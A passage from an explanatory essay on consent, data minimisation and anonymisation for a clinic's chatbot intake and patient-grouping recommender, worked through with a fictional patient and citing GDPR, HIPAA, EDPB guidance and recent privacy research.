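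*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) suggests that chatbots could partly protect patients' privacy by helping them remove identifying details from their answers. In the experiment, a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a sensitive topic but not a medical one. One group could not change their answers afterwards, another could edit them freely, and a third got suggestions from a language model, such as replacing "18 years old" with "young adult". The suggestions significantly reduced identifying details without making the answers less relevant or clear, while free editing sometimes led people to disclose more. All three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so patients' sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

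Ana's clinic could show her what the software extracted from the chat before any of it reaches the recommender. She might keep "works nights" and delete a remark about feeling low. Her choice of what to share would then be much closer to the deliberate decision the first premise assumes.

### What did she permit by typing?

The second premise is reasonable for uses Ana would expect, such as her coach acting on a high potassium reading she reports. The premise is weaker for uses she does not know about, and research on consumer chatbots suggests there are many.

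*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published terms, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default. With at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply made the whole conversation available for training, even if the user had opted out. At another, agreeing to training extended storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deleted the chat. Every provider reserved the right to have staff or contractors read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the chat window.

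The review covers what companies publish rather than what they do, and companies often change their terms. It also covers consumer services, whereas a clinic would normally negotiate a contract with its supplier, so it is most relevant to a patient who takes the same questions to a consumer chatbot after the clinic closes. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for such conversations, with no training, no advertising, short storage and as little human review as possible. Nobody has yet tested whether it would work at scale.

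Users often misunderstand the controls they have. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 29% knew they could opt out of model training, and 7% had done so. When shown a mock-up of the setting, 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from their data, and another 10% thought it would do nothing.

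ChatGPT's memory feature can keep what a user says after the conversation ends. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each saved memory for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. More than 95% of the memories followed a message with no such request. Keyword matching probably missed some unusual phrasings, but not enough to change the result. The feature also tended to save passing symptoms as lasting traits. If a clinic's software did this, it could save Ana's message "I felt low this week" as "has depression".

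There is also evidence that many people do not mind. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats. Hassan, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding User Concerns in AI Health Chatbots*, labelled 1,100 app-store reviews of eight health chatbots by hand and found only 7 that mentioned privacy or security. Reviews mostly record what users notice, and few users can see where their data go. Still, these results suggest that many patients would agree if the clinic asked, which makes it hard to justify not asking.

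### Is grouping part of her care?

The third premise does not distinguish between two uses of Ana's data. The clinic can use her answers to find advice for her, and it can keep them to find advice for other people.

In the nearest-neighbour example, the software needed Ana's sleep and exercise figures to find that Carla and Ben were most like her. Now that it has suggested swimming and cycling, the clinic can remove her row from the pool without changing her suggestions. If the clinic kept the row, it would be for the next patient who sleeps five hours and hardly exercises.

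The clinic can separate the two uses with k-means, even though Ana's figures would ordinarily help to set the average of her own group. It can compute the centroids from the other five patients and then place her. Ben and Carla average (5, 2.5), and Ana at (5, 1) is much closer to that than to the other centroid at (8, 6), so she ends up in the same group without contributing to it.

So the third premise is true only of the first use. The recommender keeps an exact record of each patient, and a supplier may hold a copy. A defender of the clinic could compare this to doctors, who have always learned from earlier patients without asking permission, but a doctor's memory is vague and professional secrecy covers it.

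A better reply is that Ana should in fairness contribute her data, since she benefits from Carla's and Ben's. That is a good reason for her to consent, and perhaps for a legislature to make contribution the default, but it does not show that she has already consented.

The clinic could therefore ask a separate question: "May we also keep your answers to help choose suggestions for other patients? Your own coaching will not change if you say no."

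### An invitation from an employer

Suppose the bakery pays for the programme and the shift manager invites Ana to join. The EDPB considers consent a poor basis for most uses of employees' data by employers, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. It accepts consent in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. Its example is a film crew in an office, where staff who do not want to appear on camera get equivalent desks elsewhere.

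Pressure at work could make Ana's consent invalid even if the clinic, not the bakery, is the controller of the coaching data and has no power over her job. The EDPB treats consent as invalid when any inappropriate pressure prevents a free choice. If the manager promises the first choice of holidays to the shift with the most participants, Nuno's refusal to join reduces his colleagues' chance of getting it. Ana may then sign up to avoid being the next person they blame.

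The clinic can reduce the pressure by sending the invitations itself, never telling the bakery who joined and not letting the bakery reward workers for joining. A free gym pass for participants is a borderline case. The EDPB does not forbid every incentive, but the clinic would have to show that people could still say no, and a worker with little money may find even a small reward hard to turn down.

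### A patient who describes a relative

When the bot asks about family history, Ana writes that her mother has diabetes and stopped taking her tablets last year. Ana can consent to the use of her own data, but not for her mother, who is an adult and knows nothing about the chat. Leaving out the mother's name does not solve this, because the clinic knows who Ana is and can therefore tell whom she is describing.

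The GDPR exempts purely personal activities such as talking about one's family, so Ana has done nothing wrong, but the exemption does not cover the clinic. Doctors need family history, and asking every relative for permission would be unworkable, so clinics have to rely on a legal basis other than consent for this part of an intake conversation.

Having a parent with diabetes raises Ana's risk, so the clinic can record her mother's diabetes as a fact about Ana. The clinic learns nothing useful about Ana from her mother's missed tablets. Ana's coach does not need that information, and there is no good argument for using it in a recommender that serves strangers. The clinic could design the bot to ask only whether a parent or sibling has a listed condition, and to delete anything else about the relative.

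### Withdrawal after the clusters exist

Three months later Ana withdraws her consent to the use of her data for other patients. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so the clinic does not have to retract the suggestion of "short walks" that a newcomer received because of her data. But it has to stop using her data for this purpose and erase them unless it has another legal ground to keep them. It can still keep her medical record for her own treatment.

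For nearest-neighbour matching, the clinic deletes her row from the pool. For a centroid, it takes her out of the average. If a group has n members with centroid μ, and Ana's data are x, the new centroid is:

μ′ = (nμ − x) / (n − 1)

Ana's group has three members and a centroid of (5, 2), so their values total (15, 6). Subtracting Ana's (5, 1) leaves (10, 5), and dividing by the two remaining members gives a new centroid of (5, 2.5). The clinic has to do this before it deletes her row, or it will no longer know what to subtract.

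One subtraction corrects the average, but Ana may also have influenced which groups formed, because the original run used her as a starting point. To remove that influence, the clinic has to rerun the clustering without her. In this example, starting from Ben and Carla produces the same two groups. Even with 200 participants, a new run takes a computer very little time.

A neural network has no such simple remedy. During training, the software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little after each example or batch of examples. In the simplest version, one step is:

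w′ = w − η∇L(w, x)

w stands for the current weights, x for one patient's data, L for the model's error on that patient and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. If the software processes Ana's data early on, it calculates every later step from weights that her data have already changed, so subtracting her step at the end would not produce the weights that training without her data would have reached.

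The certain remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without Ana's data. This might take minutes for a small network trained on data from her programme. But Malki and colleagues explain in their 2025 review of earlier research that retraining a large language model for each request is not feasible. They also found that "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining, worked unreliably on large models, and that no company had put them into widespread use. Yet nearly half of the survey's participants expected that deleting their chats would remove, within a few days, what a model had learned from them.

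The legal duty to erase covers personal data, so it probably applies to the weights only if someone could still extract information about Ana from them. A clinic that wants to make a clear promise about withdrawal has good reason to use averages and rows instead of a trained network, or at least a network small enough to retrain. If the clinic cannot undo the training, it should tell patients before they agree.

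### Broad consent, dynamic consent and opt-out

The clinic will find it difficult to ask about every use in advance if it does not yet know what those uses will be. Under broad consent, Ana would agree to let her data be used in an area of research, such as diet and kidney disease, before anyone has planned the studies. The EDPB accepts this in its 2026 draft if researchers follow recognised ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. Agreement to "future research" with no stated area would be too vague. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026.

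Broad consent would not cover the ordinary running of the recommender, because the draft applies only to genuine scientific research and choosing activities for next week's patients is a service. A study of whether the coaching lowers blood pressure could qualify. The clinic could ask for a single consent to care and research only if the two are interrelated and both need the data. Otherwise it has to ask about the research separately, and Ana can refuse without losing her coaching.

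With dynamic consent, the clinic asks Ana again for each new project, so she knows what she is agreeing to but has to keep answering. One reviewer in the study by Hassan and colleagues found it annoying to accept terms every time the app opened. If Ana's programme lost users as fast as the commercial health apps that Eiselt and colleagues described, at most about 20 of its 201 participants would remain after 90 days to answer a new request. A clinic with human coaches may keep more of them. But because the clinic can't treat silence as consent, the pool of consenting patients would shrink and consist increasingly of the most committed, whose habits may not suit the rest.

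With an opt-out, the clinic uses Ana's data unless she objects. This is not consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative action. An opt-out can still serve as a safeguard where a law permits the use on another ground, as the European Health Data Space does for secondary use of health records. Opt-outs produce large and fairly complete datasets, but a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of agreement when, as in the UK survey, fewer than a third of users know that the option exists.

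### Whether care should rest on consent at all

Some of these difficulties disappear if the clinic stops relying on consent as its legal basis for using data in care. The EDPB states that consent is the wrong basis for data that a service needs to fulfil a contract. It also doubts that public authorities can usually rely on consent, which matters if Ana's clinic belongs to a public health service. The clinic cannot coach Ana safely without knowing about her kidneys. If it asks permission to record this information and turns her away when she refuses, she has no real choice. Ana still has to agree to the coaching, as patients do with any treatment, but that agreement is separate from the legal basis for using her data. Similarly, HIPAA generally lets providers use records for treatment without a signed authorisation.

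A clinic that doesn't have to ask for consent may stretch the word "care" to cover whatever its software does. Distinguishing advice for Ana from advice for other patients limits this risk. The clinic can use her data for her own coaching on a legal ground other than consent, as long as it tells her what it does. It should ask for her consent to keep her data in the pool for other patients, unless a specific law allows that use and sets safeguards.

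Asking patients for consent to be grouped lets some refuse, which can make recommendations worse for the others. If Carla refuses to join the pool, Ana's two nearest neighbours become Ben and David, and her coach sees running instead of swimming. David sleeps and exercises far more than Ana, so the suggestion fits her less well. In a pool of 200, one refusal would rarely matter, but a hundred might, especially if people with the rarest conditions were the most likely to refuse.

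## How much data the grouping needs

Even if all 201 participants agreed to join the pool, Ana's clinic could not collect every detail that might prove useful. Consent gives the clinic a legal ground for using data, but other rules limit how much it may collect, pass on and keep.

### Minimisation, storage limitation and minimum necessary

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) explains each condition separately. Data are adequate if there are enough of them for the purpose, so a clinic may have to collect more, for example about a group that its records barely cover. They are relevant if they have a bearing on the purpose, and limited to what is necessary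 if the clinic could not get similar results with less. The purpose also has to be specific. "Improving user experience" is generally too vague, but "suggesting activities for a coach to choose from" is specific enough to test.

Article 5(1)(e) adds storage limitation, which means the clinic may keep data that identify Ana only as long as the purpose requires. The recommender needs the transcript of her intake conversation only until the software has extracted her answers and she has checked them. It needs her row for as long as it matches her with other people. Her medical record has its own retention period, often many years, but that period does not entitle the clinic to keep a copy in the recommender for as long.

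HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires a clinic or its contractor to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more patient information than they need for the purpose. Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, so a clinic in Chicago could send Ana's whole record to a kidney specialist. The exemption does not cover the clinic's internal uses, and it would not normally cover what the clinic sends to a chatbot supplier, because the supplier is not normally a healthcare provider. The standard therefore limits how much of Ana's record the clinic can copy into the recommender. It does not restrict what the chatbot asks her, because its limit on requests applies only to those made to other organisations that HIPAA binds.

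### Why grouping strains these rules

A designer who clusters patients does not know beforehand which details will separate them usefully, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug knows which facts affect the dose. Trying every combination of details soon becomes impractical as their number grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that p features have 2^p possible subsets, so 10 features give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. A clinic that collects everything and lets the software find what matters will already hold the unneeded data by the time anyone can identify it.

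Free conversation makes this worse. If the bot asks how long Ana sleeps, she may answer that she managed five hours because she was worrying about the rent. The recommender needs only the number 5, but the transcript also contains her money troubles, and people often disclose more as a chat goes on. The GDPR gives the designer little help here because it sets out principles without prescribing how to implement them technically, as *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026) notes.

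### A test the clinic can run

The clinic can check whether it needs a feature by taking the feature away:

1. Write down the purpose.
2. Group the patients using every feature, and record what the software suggests for each of them.
3. Remove one feature, group the patients again and count how many get different suggestions.
4. Show a coach the old and new suggestions for those patients, without revealing which are which.
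5. If the coach sees no loss, stop collecting the feature, delete the stored values and repeat the test on the features that remain.

The count in step 3, as a share of all patients, is:

C(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ(F) ≠ rᵢ(F∖f)]

Here n is the number of patients, F is the full set of features, f is the one removed, and rᵢ is the set of suggestions for patient i. The bracket is 1 if the suggestions differ and 0 if they don't. The clinic should run k-means from several starting points each time and keep the result with the lowest J, the total squared distance. Otherwise the clinic could mistake the effect of an unlucky start for the effect of removing f.

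For the six patients in the earlier example, let the suggestions be the usual activities of the other people in the same group:

| Data the software uses | Feature removed | Patients with different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, exercise | Sleep | 0 of 6 |
| Sleep, exercise | Exercise | 0 of 6 |
| Sleep, exercise, night work (0 or 1) | Night work | 0 of 6 |
| Sleep, exercise, age in years | Age | 6 of 6 |
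| Sleep, exercise, age in decades | Age | 0 of 6 |

In this small group, the people who sleep little also exercise little, so either measure alone produces the same two groups. Either can therefore be removed if the other is kept, but removing both would leave nothing to group by. This is why step 5 removes one feature at a time.

The results for age show a more serious weakness. Ages differ by up to 27 years, while hours of sleep differ by at most 5, so age in years dominates the distance and puts Ben and Farid in one group and everyone else in another. Removing age changes everybody's suggestions if the clinic records it in years, but nobody's if it records the same ages in decades. The count therefore measures how much a feature influences the result, which depends partly on the feature's units, and not whether that influence is good. The clinic should put its features on comparable scales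 first, and it still needs the coach's judgement in step 4.

The clinic also has to test the method it uses. Leaving out exercise doesn't change the k-means groups, but it changes the suggestions for two of the six patients under nearest-neighbour matching with two neighbours. Carla gets football instead of stationary cycling, and Elif gets swimming instead of hiking.

### What a job title adds

All six patients have different jobs, so a job title singles out each of them and could help an outsider identify Ana. In the table, the only fact about work that seemed relevant was whether someone works nights, and it changed no suggestions. A clinic that looked only at advice would have no reason to delete the job title first. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of video surveillance, treats the leakage of private information as a measure as important as usefulness. Under that approach, the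 clinic should delete the job title first, because it exposes more than hours of sleep do and is no more useful.

But a low overall count can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the clinic runs the test on all 201 participants, 12 of whom work nights, and removing night work from the data changes the suggestions for 10 people, 9 of them night workers. The change affects 5% of all participants but three quarters of the night workers, and it may well matter to them. Ana, for example, goes to bed when most people are starting work, so she would lose sleep if she went to the nine o'clock swimming class that suits Carla.

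The clinic can keep this benefit without the job title by asking, "Do you usually sleep during the day?" The answer reveals less about Ana than "night-shift baker". The question is also better because it covers people such as a nurse on rotating shifts or the father of a newborn.

### From a principle to a measurable rule

Research on recommenders has found ways to measure data minimisation, though mostly with films, songs and shops. Biega and colleagues proposed that a company should state its purpose as a level of performance and then look for the least data that reaches it. They tested this on about 2,500 users of the film-rating site MovieLens and about 2,200 people who had rated places on Google. With all the MovieLens data, one of their methods, nearest-neighbour matching, had a typical error of 0.915 on a scale from half a star to five stars. With only 15 randomly chosen ratings per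 user, which withheld 79% of the data on average, the error rose to 0.963.

The average loss was small, but some individuals lost far more. In the paper's figures, the users who lost most tended to be those with low errors to begin with, although the paper suggests that minimisation most harms users whom the system already serves badly. The reduction in data also depended on other people's data, because the algorithms had learned from the complete ratings of 70% of the users. A clinic could likewise ask new patients for little data only if earlier patients had supplied a lot.

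*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) addresses when to stop collecting data. Error usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, roughly following the curve a·n^(−b), where n is the amount of data and a and b are constants. The paper's software fits separate curves to different stages of collection and stops when the expected improvement from one more item drops below a chosen threshold. In one test on Google ratings, it stopped at 41% of the data, very close to the best stopping point in hindsight, 42%. A single curve would have continued to 62%. The estimates were less reliable on smaller datasets, and the smallest had 500 users, so a programme with 201 patients could not rely much on such a curve.

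Biega and colleagues had used the same amount of data for every user. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, looked instead for the smallest part of each person's history that kept a set share of performance:

minimise |I| subject to R(I) / R(H) ≥ η

The procedure keeps part of a person's full history (I out of H) so that the quality of the recommendations (R) stays at or above a required share (η) of what the full history would give. The tests used data from Netflix, MovieLens and a large song dataset. With η at 98%, one recommender needed 49% to 67% of the data, depending on the dataset, and a simpler one needed 16% to 49%. With η at 100%, the first recommender needed about 98% of the data. Whether most of a person's history is "necessary" can therefore depend on whether a 2% loss in quality is acceptable, and the GDPR gives no figure. The procedure also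 needs the full history before it can choose what to drop, so it helps with storage limitation but does not reduce the initial collection.

In the most recent work, *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) apply the idea to chatbot messages. They searched for the version of each message that revealed the least personal information but still got an equally good answer. For open-ended requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details, such as names, places and jobs, and needed 5.7% in their original form. A very small model needed 69.7% in their original form. The models were poor at predicting which details they could do without, and on medical exam questions they nearly always kept too much, so a clinic shouldn't simply ask its chatbot which data it needs.

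Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, ran a version of the feature-removal test on 384 messages, each with five sensitive statements. They deleted one statement at a time and had a scoring model rate the new reply. Deleting health details barely changed the score when the user wanted a task carried out (a gain of 0.19 points), but lowered it by 5.78 points when the user wanted a personal conversation. Deleting health details and personal interests together lowered the score more than their separate results suggested. The scores measure the quality of replies, not users' health.

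### Short surveys, open conversations and checklists

Two recent systems show how much the design of the intake affects what a clinic collects. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests antidepressants, using models built from the insurance data of about 3.7 million patients. The developers started with 40,784 items of medical history and kept 1,499, including 700 diagnoses and 550 medications. Each model uses only 22 to 232 of these items, depending on the treatment.

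The developers built two kinds of intake for the tool. One is a multiple-choice survey that asks only about the main predictors, chooses each question based on earlier answers, and takes fewer than 13 questions on average. The other is an open conversation that can cover all 1,499 items and counts anything the patient leaves out as not having happened. The developers prefer the conversation because patients need to recall only their own history and don't have to say no to a long list. That saves patients effort, but it also invites them to talk about things that none of the models use. To justify the conversation as necessary, a clinic would need evidence that it leads to better advice than the survey. A study of whether the conversational intake gives effective advice was still under way when the paper appeared.

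Along with its advice, the tool lists facts the patient did not report that would have changed the recommendation. Any clinic could use such a list to ask a few decisive follow-up questions instead of asking every patient everything.

*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) presents Symptio, a prototype that works from a checklist. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words before an appointment, and the software fills in fields that doctors commonly use, such as when a pain began and which medicines the patient takes. It asks about empty fields and stops when it has filled all the required ones. In 87 of 100 simulated cases, the result fully matched the reference record. The researchers found 58 errors in individual fields, 28 of medium severity. They have not yet tested the system on real patients.

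The stopping rule prevents an endless chat, but it does more to prevent collecting too little data than to prevent collecting too much. The checklist includes a review of the body's organ systems and the patient's last meal or drink. A doctor may need these details for a new pain, but an exercise coach probably doesn't. Patients can also type whatever they like before the software stops, and their words go to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Ana's clinic could combine a short list of fields with questions that depend on earlier answers, such as asking about potassium only if a patient reports kidney disease.

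### Filtering text before it leaves the phone

A clinic that uses an outside company's model can also reduce what the company receives. Suppose Ana types that she is 43, bakes at night at a named bakery, had a potassium reading of 5.8 mmol/L last Tuesday and wants ideas for lunch. A small model on her phone could delete the bakery, change "43" to "in her forties" and "last Tuesday" to "this month", and leave the potassium reading unchanged. The company's model would answer the edited message, and the phone would put her details back where the reply needs them. Changing the date helps somewhat because Yan and Liu grade an exact date as more sensitive than a month.

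Generalising a detail usually preserves more meaning than deleting it. In *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, Hu, Yu and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on invented messages in which every personal detail mattered to the request. Generalised text scored 0.431 for useful information kept, while text with the details deleted scored 0.228. Only 30% of the medical messages passed the system's own checks for both privacy and usefulness, compared with 57% of the legal ones.

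Those checks also missed a lot. In a separate set of 160 messages, 159 still contained sensitive values word for word after filtering, often because the software replaced one mention of a value but missed another. A simple search-and-delete step removed the rest, but then the text could no longer be used to answer any question that depended on an exact value. For Ana, that could mean losing the potassium reading that should determine her lunch.

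Replacing health details with made-up ones is riskier still. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this scored about 14 points worse than deleting them when the user wanted a task carried out. If the phone replaced Ana's kidney disease with asthma, the hosted model might suggest a banana. Small models also make copying errors. *PAAC* (2026) found that an on-device model sometimes lost or misplaced the units and symbols next to numbers, which is dangerous in a laboratory result.

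A filter small enough to run on a phone also misses sensitive information. Liu and colleagues trained one for this purpose, and even in its stricter mode it missed 40.5% of the sensitive statements. Removing every name and number would still not hide what Ana is asking about. In *Ask Without Telling* (2026), a hosted model could identify the purpose of a request 93% to 99% of the time after a filter had removed the sensitive values, about as often as without the filter. Breaking the request into disguised questions kept the answers just as useful but took about six or seven rounds instead of one.

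Filtering protects Ana from the model's supplier but not from the clinic, which still needs her real answers to group her. The clinic can group patients without a hosted model, so it has little reason to send the table to anyone.

### Patients who are unlike the rest

The best argument against collecting less data is that it may harm the patients who already fit the software worst. A feature that seems useless for most people may be the only one that distinguishes a small group. The depression survey stays short partly by leaving out combinations of characteristics that fewer than 100 patients shared. That cut-off is small among millions of patients, but in a programme of 201 it would exclude almost everyone with an unusual condition. Leysen and colleagues found that some people's histories were much harder to shorten than others of the same length, and suggested that unusual or changing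 tastes might be the reason.

More data sometimes help. When Alemi and colleagues built separate models for African American patients, a measure of how well the nortriptyline model explained patients' responses rose from 9% to 30%. Using that model requires the patient's ethnicity, which is special category data under the GDPR. The requirement that data be adequate can support collecting it in such a case. But the developers kept the general model for 10 of the 14 treatments they compared, so the result doesn't justify recording ethnicity wherever it might help.

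The clinic can answer much of the objection by counting changed suggestions separately for night workers, kidney patients and other small groups, and by keeping any feature that one of these groups needs. It could then ask only the patients in that group the extra questions. But the patients who are easiest to recognise would then hand over the most data. Shanmugam and colleagues similarly found that software choosing which data to request took a large share from a small number of users. Extra questions also won't always help. If Ana is the only night worker with kidney disease, recording both facts shows that she is unusual but doesn't supply a similar patient to learn from.

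The clinic can protect patients and still minimise data by using some facts outside the grouping. Ana's low-potassium diet matters because certain foods could harm her, whatever other patients eat. The clinic can match her on sleep and exercise, then check every suggestion against a list of her medical restrictions before it reaches the coach. The salt substitute in Carla's diet plan would fail that check, and Ana's diagnosis would not have to enter the pool.

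## Whether records and transcripts can be made anonymous

A university wants to study the coaching programme and asks Ana's clinic for a copy of the participants' records and intake conversations. If the clinic makes the copy anonymous, the GDPR does not govern what the university does with it. HIPAA also stops protecting data that a clinic has "de-identified", but it uses a different test, and data that pass it may still be personal data under the GDPR.

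Deleting the names would not make the copy anonymous, because it would still contain quasi-identifiers, details such as age or occupation that do not identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination. Anyone who recognised Ana from these details would have re-identified her, meaning they had linked a record without a name to the person it describes.

### HIPAA's two methods

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, the clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to her relatives, household or employer. They include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year and places smaller than a state. The clinic may keep any age below 90, and it may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last of the 18 kinds is any other unique number, characteristic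 or code. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone.

Occupation is not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove, so Ana's row could still read "woman, 43, night-shift baker, kidney disease, low-potassium diet, Illinois, 2026". The bakery's name would have to be removed because the bakery is her employer.

The alternative is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude, and document why, that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HIPAA gives no figure for "very small". This method is more flexible, since an expert might let the clinic keep the dates of Ana's blood tests, which the university needs, if it removes her job from the record.

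Researchers disagree about whether Safe Harbor's fixed list of identifiers covers hospital names. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, state that Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove its own name. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, count hospital and building names under the list's catch-all category, because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify one child. The list does not explicitly mention hospitals, but it is safer to remove a hospital's name because it often reveals the town, which is on the list.

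### The European and British tests

The GDPR has no such list. Under recital 26, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether a person is identifiable, the clinic has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Ana's job therefore counts, as does anything else that helps to distinguish her.

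The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, explain how European regulators understand this test. The chance of identifying somebody has to be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. Searching the web and hiring a firm with skills the recipient lacks both count as means of identification. The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection but cannot replace it.

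Under the draft, if the clinic's method protects only 195 of the 201 participants and the clinic keeps everyone's data in one file, the whole file counts as personal data.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. According to *Anonymous to whom*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, they largely carry over from a 2014 opinion. Roughly, nobody should be able to pick out one person's record, connect it with other data about the same person, or infer something specific and meaningful about anyone from the data. A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and one that fails a criterion needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. Ana's transcript would fail the first criterion because no two people write the same conversation.

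The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends testing whether a "motivated intruder" could identify somebody. This is a reasonably competent person who starts with no inside knowledge, searches the internet and public records, and questions people who might know more. The intruder has no hacking skills and does not commit crimes. The EDPB's list of people to consider is longer and, depending on the circumstances, includes rogue employees, neighbours and cybercriminals. The wording of the British test has not changed, but the test has become harder to pass because an intruder can now use a language model with web search.

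| Test | What has to be true | Ana's job title |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | The clinic has removed 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the rest could identify anyone | May stay |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | An expert finds a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone | The expert decides |
| GDPR, recital 26 | The chance of identification, by means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant | Adds to the risk |
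| UK motivated intruder | A competent and determined outsider without special skills would fail | Adds to the risk |

### Anonymous for one holder and personal for another

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

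The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, and it later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a random 33-digit code in place of each name. Only the SRB could use the codes to identify the commenters. The comments were therefore pseudonymised data, which contains no direct identifiers but can still be linked to a person with additional information. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them.

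The Court held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. The Court therefore rejected the Supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone as long as the key exists somewhere.

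The SRB nevertheless lost on the complaint. When it collected the comments, it had to inform people of who would receive their data, because the comments were personal data for the SRB at that time. Whether they were later personal data for Deloitte made no difference. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in line with the GDPR.

If Ana's clinic sends coded rows to the university and keeps the key, it is in the SRB's position, and the rows remain personal data at the clinic. When the clinic collects participants' answers, it has to tell them that a university may receive the answers, even if the answers will be coded first. Whether the rows are also personal data at the university depends on whether the university could identify the participants.

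The clinic's chatbot supplier cannot use the same argument. The EDPB considers that a company working on the clinic's behalf has to judge whether data are personal from the clinic's perspective, so data that are personal for the clinic are also personal for the supplier. A research institute that sets its own aims and methods may instead judge from its own perspective. But if it passes the data to a recipient who might be able to identify patients, the rows count as personal data for that transfer. The National Law Review reported that the European Commission has proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data along the lines of this ruling, and that EU regulators are markedly uneasy about the proposal.

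Anonymity is hardest to achieve when information is published, because anyone may read it. If the clinic put a success story about "a night-shift baker, 43, with kidney disease" on its website, it would have to consider whether her neighbours and colleagues could recognise her from what they already know.

### How many people match Ana

A rough calculation shows why a few ordinary details can be enough. Suppose Ana's town has 60,000 inhabitants. Of these, 3.5% are women in her age band, 1 person in 500 is a baker and 1 in 10 has kidney disease. All these rates are invented. The expected number of people who match on every point is:

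60,000 × 0.035 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 0.42

The town has 2,100 women in her age band, of whom 4.2 would be bakers, of whom 0.42 would have kidney disease.

The figure of 0.42 is the average number of people who would fit the description by coincidence in a town like Ana's, not an outsider's chance of finding her. Ana fits it, so the outsider's chance depends on how many other people do. By the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for rare coincidences, the chance that nobody else fits is e^(−0.42), or about 66%. An outsider who listed everyone who fits and picked one at random would pick Ana with a probability of (1 − e^(−0.42)) / 0.42, or about 82%.

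Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, meaning that women in their early forties are as likely to be bakers as anyone else in town, and bakers are as likely as others to have kidney disease. Neither is quite true. Children and pensioners rarely bake for a living, so the share of bakers among people of Ana's age must be higher than in the whole town. If it is 1 in 250, the expected number doubles to 0.84, and the chance that Ana is the only match falls to 43%. But kidney disease is more common in old age. If only 1 in 25 women of her age had it, the original expected number would fall to about 0.17, and her chance of being the only match would rise to about 85%.

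Her diet is the clearest example of the problem, because hardly anyone without kidney disease avoids potassium. Multiplying by the rate for the whole town would badly underestimate the number of matches. The calculation should instead use the rate among people who already match on the other points. If half of the town's bakers work nights and 1 in 10 kidney patients keeps to such a diet, the expected number of matches falls to 0.021, and there is about a 98% probability that Ana is the only match.

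The calculation also shows why Safe Harbor removes the town. In a state of 12 million people with the same rates, about 84 people would share Ana's age band, sex, job and illness. Safe Harbor leaves in her exact age, shift and diet, which would reduce that number further.

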